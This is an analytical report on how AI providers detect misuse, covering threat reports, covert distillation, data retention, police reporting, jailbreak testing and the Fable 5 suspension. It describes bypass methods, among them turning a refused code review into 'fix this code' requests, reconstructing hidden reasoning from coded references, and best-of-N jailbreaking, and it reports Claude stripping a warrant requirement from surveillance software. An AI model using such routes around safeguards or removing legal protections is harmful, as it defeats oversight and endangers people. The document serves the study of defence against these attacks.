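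Stolen keys weaken most of the links investigators rely on, because the payment details and account history belong to an honest customer. A change in how the key is used can still be a clue. If a company that has used Claude only to process invoices suddenly starts probing political parties' websites, someone should check whether its key has been stolen.

In Mali, a single subscriber, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to write software for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. At the subscriber's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes dossiers on people's phone numbers. The platform runs on local computers with a local model, so banning the subscriber ended Claude's programming help but did not affect the surveillance. Misuse detection would have had to catch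 this project while Claude was still writing the software.

A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to prepare daily material for a radio station, including attacks on France and the domestic opposition. Listeners had no way to know that the station's supposedly local journalism came from a Russian operation. Anthropic found the account after a tip from the investigative group All Eyes on Wagner.

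Only one of the report's cases involved Fable or Mythos models, and it was distillation. This is weaker evidence for those models' safeguards than it seems, because Fable 5 was public for less than three of the nine months and Mythos models were never open to the public.

There is better evidence that strong safeguards push people towards weaker models. One researcher in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude exchanged thousands of messages with it about adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's biology classifiers had confined the work to the company's weakest class of models, and Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical. This restriction limited the uplift, but a provider must therefore keep monitoring its old models for misuse that safeguards prevent on its new ones.

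### What attackers reveal to the model

Some attackers describe their whole operation when they ask for help with paperwork. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains that the Russian group ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know who employed them. The group mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see the group use it to create propaganda.

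A propaganda filter would therefore have blocked little, but the reports gave investigators an outline of the operation. The reports came too late to prevent the operation from reaching the public. OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category Five on a six-category scale of public reach, the first it had disrupted at that level. The Iranian operation had already placed almost 100 articles under false names.

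OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes similar behaviour in another network, whose members asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed their security precautions. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reports that an Iranian hacking group posed as university students to get Gemini's help with malware. The group made the same mistake by pasting in code that contained its encryption keys and the addresses of its control servers, which allowed a wider disruption of its campaign. Refusing the first suspicious request might have protected the attackers by ending the conversation before they revealed this. But a provider that keeps answering to learn more is also helping with the attack, so the chance to learn more is rarely a good reason to delay a block.

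OpenAI's investigations can also start from small clues. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how some AI-generated social media posts led investigators to the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel. The institute's website contained copied academic work and an index of countries' "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. The campaign seems to have had a small audience. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that researchers listed by the institute say it falsely claimed them as affiliates, which gives part of OpenAI's account outside support.

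Google's reports place more emphasis on hacking. In May, Google announced that it had found an attacker with an exploit for an unknown software flaw, and that it believed AI had helped develop the exploit. It was the first such case Google had found. The attacker had planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks that finding it may have prevented this. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) summarises the company's September findings. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from simple prompts to teams of autonomous agents. Agents leave more requests for a monitor to examine, but they give investigators less time.

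### Distillation through thousands of accounts

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, is a normal way to make a small model from a large one. Anthropic objects to companies that do it secretly with Claude, through accounts opened with false identities, stolen cards or stolen keys. A question from such a campaign may look exactly like one from a programmer, so the provider has to recognise the campaign from its volume, its repeated instructions and the links between its accounts.

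Anthropic attributes campaigns since February 2026 to seven Chinese companies. For five of them, it has published how many exchanges it observed:

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not published |
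| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 |

The other two obtained Claude's answers indirectly. SenseTime bought records of conversations from data vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a service that resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, probably to collect its customers' conversations.

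At Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, each account averaged about 850, or one every 100 seconds, day and night. No person chats like that, but a legitimate company's software might, so the rate alone doesn't prove misuse. Alibaba also added the same instruction to each request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before its answer. Thousands of supposedly unrelated customers are unlikely to send the same instruction by chance.

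Claude's reasoning is especially valuable because a new model can use it to learn how to work through a problem. Anthropic's software therefore withholds the full text and returns a coded reference, which lets the software look up the reasoning when the conversation continues. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and prompted Claude to turn them back into the full text.

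Anthropic has several countermeasures against distillation. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full reasoning. Fable 5's launch classifiers also covered distillation, with the usual fallback to Opus 4.8, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Fable 5.1 added "preserved thinking", which prevents users with new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation. Attackers had often edited this material to make Claude reveal its reasoning.

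These measures make the reasoning harder to get, but an attacker can still collect Claude's final answers. Preserved thinking also applies only to new API accounts, so older accounts may become more valuable to thieves.

Bans seem to have slowed the campaigns more than stopped them. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic's own experiments found that distillation could bring significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, so the companies may have had enough material before Anthropic acted. Zhipu gave up on extracting Fable's cybersecurity skills because the model's safeguards spoiled the results, but it then turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model.

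Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't inspect the account records behind its figures. There is still good evidence of the general problem. Google (2026) reported frequent attempts by private companies around the world to extract its models' abilities.

### What threat reports can't count

A company's report on the misuse it found can't show how much it missed. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, biosecurity specialist David Stiefel welcomes the openness of Anthropic's September report and finds it most encouraging that the company detected and disrupted the examples. But the report could include only cases that Anthropic had detected.

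Anthropic found two of the nine influence operations in the report only after a tip from outsiders. One was the Central African radio operation, and the other was a Kenyan campaign that OpenAI had noticed because its operators kept returning to ChatGPT. Anthropic's own systems might have found both later, so the tips give only a small hint of what companies miss. Still, there are probably other operations that nobody has reported.

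The total amount of misuse is just as uncertain. In a separate analysis, Anthropic counted 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. If it caught 90% of such accounts, there were about 920 in total, but if it caught 10%, there were more than 8,000. A rise in bans over time could likewise mean more attackers or better detection. Anthropic chose the cases in its September report because they were notable or new, so they can't show what typical misuse looks like.

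Estimating the harm that a ban prevented requires knowing what the attacker would have done next. Many influence operations would probably have achieved little anyway. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles, but Anthropic saw little sign of real readers. Operations are also hard to follow once they leave the platform. A banned user may finish the work elsewhere, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers may use different models for different stages.

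Monitoring can also miss harms that its designers did not define well. *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (Czerwinsky and Macdonald, 2026) argues that much AI-generated extremist material falls below the usual thresholds because systems look for obvious slogans, weapons or direct incitement. It recommends that AI companies, social media platforms and outside researchers routinely share warning signs. The tip about Kenya shows how this can help.

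Outside evidence supports some of Anthropic's claims about misuse. All Eyes on Wagner independently identified people in the radio operation, and a 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described a surveillance product much like one that Anthropic found a customer building with Claude. After the September report, The National (2026) quoted a complaint on the social network X that nobody can verify Anthropic's claims. That complaint is too sweeping, but it is stronger for the totals, how well the bans worked and the number of honest users who lost their accounts by mistake, because no outside investigator can reconstruct those from public evidence.

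### Harm before the ban

Monitoring works best against harm that builds up gradually. Suppose a scam would cost its victims $10,000 a day for 100 days. If the provider bans the operator after 30 days, it prevents $700,000 of the $1 million loss. If an attack does $1 million of damage in one day, a ban the next morning prevents none of it.

The scam figure also assumes that the operator doesn't come back. If the operator needs a week to arrange new accounts and the provider takes 30 days to ban them, the operator is active for 30 of every 37 days, and bans reduce the harm by only 19%. To do better, the provider has to find new accounts faster or make them harder to get, which is a good reason to look for the organisation behind an account and to require identification from suspicious users.

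Some attacks leave much less time to respond than the scam did. Criminals linked to the hacking group ShinyHunters used Claude to get from one stolen login to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. An investigator who reviews flags the next day can help the victim change its passwords, but the data may already have been stolen. For attacks this fast, the provider needs automatic limits, with human review afterwards.

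Preparing a catastrophe may also take a long time, which gives monitoring a better chance of catching it than the single-day example suggests. Someone who gets instructions for growing a virus still has to obtain the virus, equip a laboratory and make the method work. They may come back with questions when an experiment fails. Users in northern Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, and within hours they were asking Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic eventually banned them and shared what it knew with governments and other partners, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

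An attacker who gets the crucial answer may never return, so blocking such an answer, like the weapon recipe mentioned earlier, is safer than keeping a record. Monitoring is better suited to requests that are harmless individually.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about biology, where it wants filters for the most dangerous material, trusted access for legitimate research, and enough stored data to recognise misuse. The virologists' platform shows why the stored data matter, because its operator had deliberately routed their work through a service that kept no record of it.

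## Keeping records: privacy, retention and reports to the police

Zero data retention appeals to honest customers such as banks, hospitals and law firms, which want to protect their clients' secrets. It also appeals to the operator of the virology platform, and a provider that keeps no records protects them all.

### What a provider can see when it stores nothing

Under zero data retention, classifiers still check each request and answer in real time. They can often check earlier messages too, because software that uses a model through its programming interface usually resends the conversation with every request. A provider that stores nothing can therefore catch an attacker who splits a task within one conversation, but not one who starts a new conversation for each part.

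Some traces can remain if a customer turns on prompt caching, which saves work on repeated text. Anthropic then temporarily stores limited metadata and hashes of the prompts. A hash is a kind of fingerprint that can show whether the same text has arrived before. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking as an example of an attack that only shows up across many requests. The attacker sends hundreds of slight variations on a prompt in the hope that one will work. Hashes would be little help against this, because even a slight variation normally has a different hash.

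The agreements also have exceptions. Even with zero retention in Claude Code, Anthropic may store text when it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse. OpenAI keeps any uploaded image that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that a person can check it.

A provider that keeps no records mainly loses the ability to review past use. If a company discovers on Friday that someone stole its API key on Monday, the provider can't tell it what the thief asked in between.

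### The 30-day rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic decided that this was too little for its strongest models. Since 9 June 2026 it has required that all prompts and answers for Fable and Mythos models be kept for 30 days, on every platform that offers them. This changed nothing for people with individual plans, whose conversations Anthropic already stored, but it affected organisations with zero retention. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that the rule overrode agreements these organisations had negotiated, although they could keep those terms by staying with older models.

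By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system has flagged it. Each access is logged, and the reviewers cannot alter the log. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has flagged them or must keep them by law.

A 30-day retention period is long enough to investigate something like the 2025 espionage campaign, which Anthropic mapped in ten days. It covers only part of an operation like Alibaba's distillation, which ran from May to July. Anthropic explains why it needs to compare requests over time, but not why it chose 30 days rather than 10 or 90.

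Many businesses objected. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data would break privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That overstates the GDPR, which limits how long and for what purpose a company may keep personal data but doesn't forbid keeping it for a month. Contracts were a stronger reason to object, since a bank that lets a new company hold its data may have to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts.

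Customers who used Claude through a cloud company had a further complaint. Some had chosen Amazon Bedrock, which offers several developers' models, specifically because their data stayed inside Amazon's cloud, according to InfoQ (2026). Amazon's cloud division, AWS, now stores the Fable traffic itself and does not share it with Anthropic, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Google's arrangement is less clear. Anthropic's help page says that retained data stay in Google's cloud, while Google's documentation tells customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to enable sharing with Anthropic. Both could be true if Anthropic's tools read the data inside Google's cloud, but customers with sensitive data, such as hospitals, would want written confirmation.

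### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that more than 100 customers helped to design it. Many of them accepted that a person should look at flagged conversations, but wanted that person to be one of their own staff, who are already cleared to see privileged legal material or unpublished financial information. With all its options switched on, the system works like this:

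1. The customer stores its prompts and Claude's answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys.
2. Automated systems read a rolling window of this traffic and look for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or the use of stolen credentials.
3. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers.
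4. The customer's security team opens the flagged conversations and decides what happened.
5. The team reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*.

Anthropic runs the automated checks for customers who use its own platform. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs them and the data stay in its environment, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. Nobody at Anthropic or the cloud company can read the conversations. EFS is free, but the customer pays for storage.

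Anthropic began the rollout on 23 November with a public beta for eligible organisations, though not yet on Microsoft's Foundry platform. Until they move to EFS, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. On Bedrock, this arrangement ends on 31 December. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that the real-time classifiers still apply to these customers, but Anthropic has temporarily given up monitoring them over time, which it described in June as necessary. It presumably judged that established banks and manufacturers pose less risk than unknown accounts, which is reasonable, although credentials can be stolen from established companies too.

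### What is lost when customers review themselves

A bank's security team can judge some alerts better than Anthropic can. If Claude has been probing the bank's payment system, the team can find out whether someone authorised a test. The team can also notice when an AI agent has gone beyond its instructions, which is as dangerous for the bank as for anyone else.

The arrangement works badly when the customer is the attacker. If the virology platform's operator had qualified for EFS, they would have received the alert, learned what triggered it and been responsible for reporting it. The main protection is checking which organisations are eligible. An honest company can face a milder conflict of interest if it discovers that an employee has used Claude to attack a competitor, because reporting the attack would invite a lawsuit.

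Self-review also makes it harder to recognise one attacker at several companies. Pogorelec cites an operation that targeted about 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. If an attacker ran a similar operation through API keys stolen from ten Claude customers, each security team would see only the part that used its own company's keys. Anthropic's investigators could previously have compared all ten sets of conversations, but now they depend on reports from the ten customers, unless the automated systems compare alerts from different customers.

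Regulated firms also now have to staff the queue of alerts themselves, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* observes. A large bank already has people for this, but a small clinic may have nobody who can tell a false alarm from a real intrusion, and an alert that nobody reads is little better than no monitoring.

### OpenAI's and Google's terms

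OpenAI keeps monitoring logs of business customers' requests for up to 30 days by default, and approved customers can have their content excluded. In August it previewed Private Safety Processing, its own way of combining zero retention with monitoring over time. The conversations stay in storage that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems read them and send OpenAI the category and severity of any alert. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company can act on this information, and a customer who wants to appeal can share the conversations.

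OpenAI receives the Private Safety Processing signal whether or not the customer wants to report anything, so its system should work better against a dishonest customer. But OpenAI may have to suspend an account on evidence that none of its staff can read. An honest company suspended by mistake must then either hand over the private text or argue its case without it.

In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out that any system that detects behaviour over time has to store some information. In his view, zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer.

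OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice. It may keep flagged content and have staff read it if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. This power is sensible, but it makes the privacy promise depend on OpenAI's judgement.

Google's rules depend on the model and the contract, as Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* sets out:

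| Model on Google Cloud | What Google may store | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Most Google models | Prompts that need investigation after an automated flag, up to 90 days | Authorised Google staff |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and answers, up to 30 days, inside the customer's environment | Google staff, for flagged prompts |
| Claude Fable and Mythos, and newer GPT models | All prompts and answers, up to 30 days | Authorised Google staff, for flagged prompts |

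Customers with a negotiated Master Agreement are exempt by default from the logging in the first row and the human review in the second. These customers are probably large and well known to Google, so the exemption may reduce safety only slightly. But it makes privacy depend partly on bargaining power, and a small medical charity on the standard online terms gets less privacy than a multinational.

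### When to tell the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its monitoring flagged conversations about violence. Staff had discussed telling the police, but the company's threshold for a report was a credible or imminent plan, and it decided that the account did not show one. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the attack, and later found that the attacker had opened a second account.

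Monitoring and human review had both worked in this case, in that people read the conversations and were worried. OpenAI then banned the account, so it could no longer monitor it, and did not alert anyone who could visit the person. The police already knew the household from earlier mental health calls and had once removed guns from it. A report might have meant more to them than the conversations alone meant to OpenAI, though nobody can know whether it would have prevented the attack.

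Later in February, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria for reporting users to the police. A user no longer had to reveal a target, a method and a time before the company would consider a report. OpenAI said it would have reported the account under the new rules, and it promised a direct contact for the Canadian police.

The change is defensible, because people who plan violence rarely tell a chatbot the whole plan. But Tumbler Ridge can't show where the threshold should be, because that depends on how many other people wrote similar things and never hurt anyone. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 100 of whom reveal that they are planning an attack. A review that catches 80 of them and wrongly reports one in every 50,000 other users would send the police about 10,000 mistaken reports, or 125 for each correct one.

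A mistaken report can do much more harm than a mistaken refusal. It may bring armed officers to the home of a novelist, or of someone with intrusive violent thoughts who was trying to get help. If people learn that such conversations can lead to a police visit, some will stop having them, and the chatbot won't be able to direct them to a doctor or a crisis line. The company therefore needs stronger evidence for a report than for a ban, and a trained person should make the decision. When the evidence is strong enough for a ban but not for a report, the company can keep the conversation open, offer sources of help and check whether the user has a second account.

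The law only partly settles when an AI company must report a user. US companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, and OpenAI does so even for customers with zero retention. Federal law has long allowed communications providers to give the authorities a user's messages in an emergency that threatens life, but it doesn't require them to. Therapists in California have had a duty to protect people their patients seriously threaten since *Tarasoff*, a 1976 court decision. The comparison with a company that has read a few flagged chats is weak, because a therapist knows the patient and has professional training. The EU's Digital Services Act does require hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, but legislators wrote it mainly for posts and uploads, and it fits private conversations with a chatbot awkwardly.

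Private storage also complicates reports to the police. Under EFS, a security team at the user's employer would be the first to read a threat. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI would learn that an alert was severe but could not read the threat to judge whether it was credible.

### Whether monitoring is better than refusing

The civil-liberties objection starts from the fact that people ask chatbots about illnesses, debts, affairs and crimes they fear they have committed, often before telling anyone else. OpenAI itself argues that such conversations deserve protection like the privilege for talks with a doctor or lawyer, with exceptions for the gravest risks, such as threats to someone's life. Critics can reply that doctors do not use automated searches to check every consultation for signs of crime.

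People outside the safety team may also want the records, including thieves and governments. In 2025, a US court hearing the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. A monitor built to find bomb plots could also look for abortion advice or political dissent with little more than new instructions. The removal of the warrant requirement in Mali shows how easily someone can take a legal safeguard out of software.

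Supporters of monitoring answer that refusals also harm honest people. A provider that can't watch for patterns has to refuse more individual requests, including the vaccine researcher's as well as the attacker's. Everyone who asks a blocked question loses the answer, while most monitored users never have a person read their conversations. When a request is harmful only in combination with many others, keeping a record for 30 days seems to burden the user less than a refusal.

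That reply is persuasive for questions about software flaws or laboratory methods. It is much weaker for questions about someone's own life. Fear that a stranger will read such a question may stop the person from asking it, and a provider seldom needs a month of these records to prevent a catastrophe. The loss of privacy also can't be undone once a stranger has read the question, while a user who is refused can still look elsewhere.

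A company can use Anthropic's older models with zero retention, or accept monitoring to use the strongest ones. Individual subscribers don't have that choice, since Anthropic stores their conversations whichever model they use. If Anthropic offered them an older model without keeping records, frightened people could ask questions privately, and attackers would gain little beyond what downloadable models already provide.

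## Testing the safeguards and judging a failure

A provider that has limited its model, vetted its users and kept records still has to show that few attackers get through. The absence of known attacks proves little, because it may have missed some. So the provider has people attack the safeguards and report what they find.

### What a test can show

Before releasing a model, a provider can give outside experts time with it to look for bypasses. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak.

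A provider can also run a bug bounty, which rewards anyone who reports a bypass, as Anthropic did for its prototype classifiers. In July 2026 Anthropic began taking reports about Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform companies use to learn of security flaws. A bounty reaches more people than a hired team, but someone who finds a bypass may sell it to criminals if they pay more than the reward.

In a staged exercise, a team attacks the whole system through ordinary accounts while the provider's investigators work as usual. Unlike a test of the classifier alone, this can show whether monitoring detects the attack and how much help the team gets before the provider bans its accounts.

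The provider should decide in advance what would count as a failure, or it can later dismiss any bypass as minor. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) set a minimum standard in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a paper for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. Under this standard, no known or easily discovered combination of common jailbreak techniques should reliably get usable help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. In July they tried 1,000 random combinations on each of four models, and 500 assembled by experts. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five subjects.

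| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |

An attacker refused by Fable 5 could therefore try Grok or Gemini. Newer versions aren't always safer. Grok 4.5 no longer had the biology weaknesses that experts had found in Grok 4.3, but it was about as weak or weaker in the other four subjects.

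The zeros are good results, but they don't show that every jailbreak fails. If a share *r* of all combinations of techniques works, the chance that *n* random tries all fail is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. When *r* is 0.3%, 1,000 tries will all fail about 5% of the time, so a test of that size can't rule out a success rate of up to roughly 0.3%. There are more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of them would be more than 300,000 working jailbreaks.

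The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack of this kind that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Timm and colleagues accept that a model can meet their standard and still be insecure. They argue failing it is more informative, because other companies already use publicly described defences that would have prevented the failure.

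The standard covers only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would meet it. A provider that publishes its results on this standard should also publish the share of honest users it blocked.

### How long experts need

Testers at the UK AI Security Institute have bypassed the safeguards of every system they have tested, so they also measure how long it takes. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by a researcher at the institute, reports that the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between generations of models.

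The improvement was uneven. Davies reports that jailbreaks took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Evidently, models don't become hard to jailbreak just by becoming more capable, and safeguards are stronger on the subjects developers work to protect.

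Seven hours is a long time for a skilled tester, and a beginner would probably need far longer. An attacker might also lose several accounts if the provider bans people who probe its safeguards. But only one person has to find the jailbreak. If an expert spends 7 hours on it and shares it with 1,000 people, the effort comes to about 25 seconds per person. So the provider also needs to learn of new jailbreaks quickly and fix them.

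These figures date from 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025, before Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 existed. In June 2026, governments and companies had no agreed way to judge how serious a newly discovered bypass was.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic as saying that the company had told the government about the launch several times and that the government had not objected.

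Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute over military use of Claude that led the government to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". It also cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list for Mythos access. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. According to the Post, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

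Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 in its first days and found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. They gave the model code containing known or planted flaws. It refused to review the code for security issues but fixed the code when asked to. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw.

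Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a White House call about another subject, and officials encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

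On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, an official said. Anthropic's side recalls being told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes, without any details of the threat. The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without government approval. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off every customer.

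Anthropic's engineers went to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), the company wanted to show it had already solved the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate. The company then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

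The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could have held that view and still wanted Anthropic to close one gap, but only Anthropic has reported that CAISI held it.

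### Routine defence or a dangerous bypass

Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and has advised the US government on cybersecurity, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. Anthropic did not pay her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that Amazon's researchers had asked for help finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix, which defenders need every day. She thinks the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence.

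*'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the Amazon report. Their signatures are therefore good evidence that this kind of work is common, but weak evidence about what the researchers found.

The government acted partly because officials believed the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. One told Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos. The administration wanted anything at that level to require its approval until the country's security agencies had strengthened their defences. It also distrusted Anthropic's response. A source quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) said the company had at first called the bypass "not a real issue", while a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused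 to fix it. Both sources were anonymous, and each was sympathetic to a different side.

Anthropic's tests support Moussouris. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit demonstration. The Amazon report therefore showed no uplift over other models.

However, Amazon's researchers had used known or planted flaws that weaker models could also find. Their test can't show how Fable 5 would respond to the same request if the code contained a flaw nobody had noticed. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and an attacker can use that information too. By Anthropic's account, the model underneath Fable 5 was better at finding flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. A useful test would have given Fable 5 and the weaker models the same unexamined code and compared what they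 found. The government ran its own tests, but its directive gave no technical details, so outsiders can't tell whether it made this comparison.

The new classifier shows that Moussouris was partly right. It blocked the technique but raised more false alarms for honest programmers, even though the technique had not been shown to give attackers any advantage. Two months later, Fable 5.1 let anyone use it to look for flaws in source code, which is most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

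### A rule based on nationality

The dispute was about a task, but the directive restricted access by nationality. American export rules treat giving technology to a foreign national as an export, even to one living in the United States, so the directive applied to citizens of allied countries and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios notes that Anthropic was already keeping its most advanced models from foreign adversaries.

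A nationality rule, unlike a topic filter, uses a fact about the user, but nationality is poor evidence of what someone intends to do. Suppose 600,000 of a service's million users are foreign nationals, and ten of the million are attackers, eight of them foreign. A perfectly enforced nationality rule would stop eight attackers, but it would also shut out 599,992 honest people and leave two attackers with full access. In practice, a foreign attacker could also borrow an American's account.

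In practice, the rule was even coarser because Anthropic couldn't enforce it as written. Anthropic collects passports from some members of its trusted access programmes, but it couldn't collect them from hundreds of millions of people in one evening. As a result, the rule blocked American programmers as well as foreign ones, and it took Mythos 5 away from the vetted organisations that were using it to repair software.

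The government seems to have wanted the models taken offline. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised that the directive required this, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told him that was the goal, according to Axios. The eventual remedy had little to do with nationality. Anthropic changed how the classifier handled one task, and foreigners could use the model again once the controls ended. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what, if anything, had changed to keep foreign nationals out.

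Export controls have accidentally restricted defenders before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement between countries to control exports of weapons and dual-use technology, added "intrusion software" to its list. The wording was so broad that it also covered people who report software flaws or respond to break-ins. Moussouris and other experts spent years negotiating exemptions for them.

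The directive's legal basis was also uncertain. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls it the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was "on very shaky legal ground", because the powers were not designed for publicly available systems that people use online. The government withdrew the controls after 18 days, before any court ruled on them.

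### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

After the suspension, Anthropic published Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a draft scale for comparing jailbreaks. It has five levels: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to get a level.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
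|---|---|---|---|
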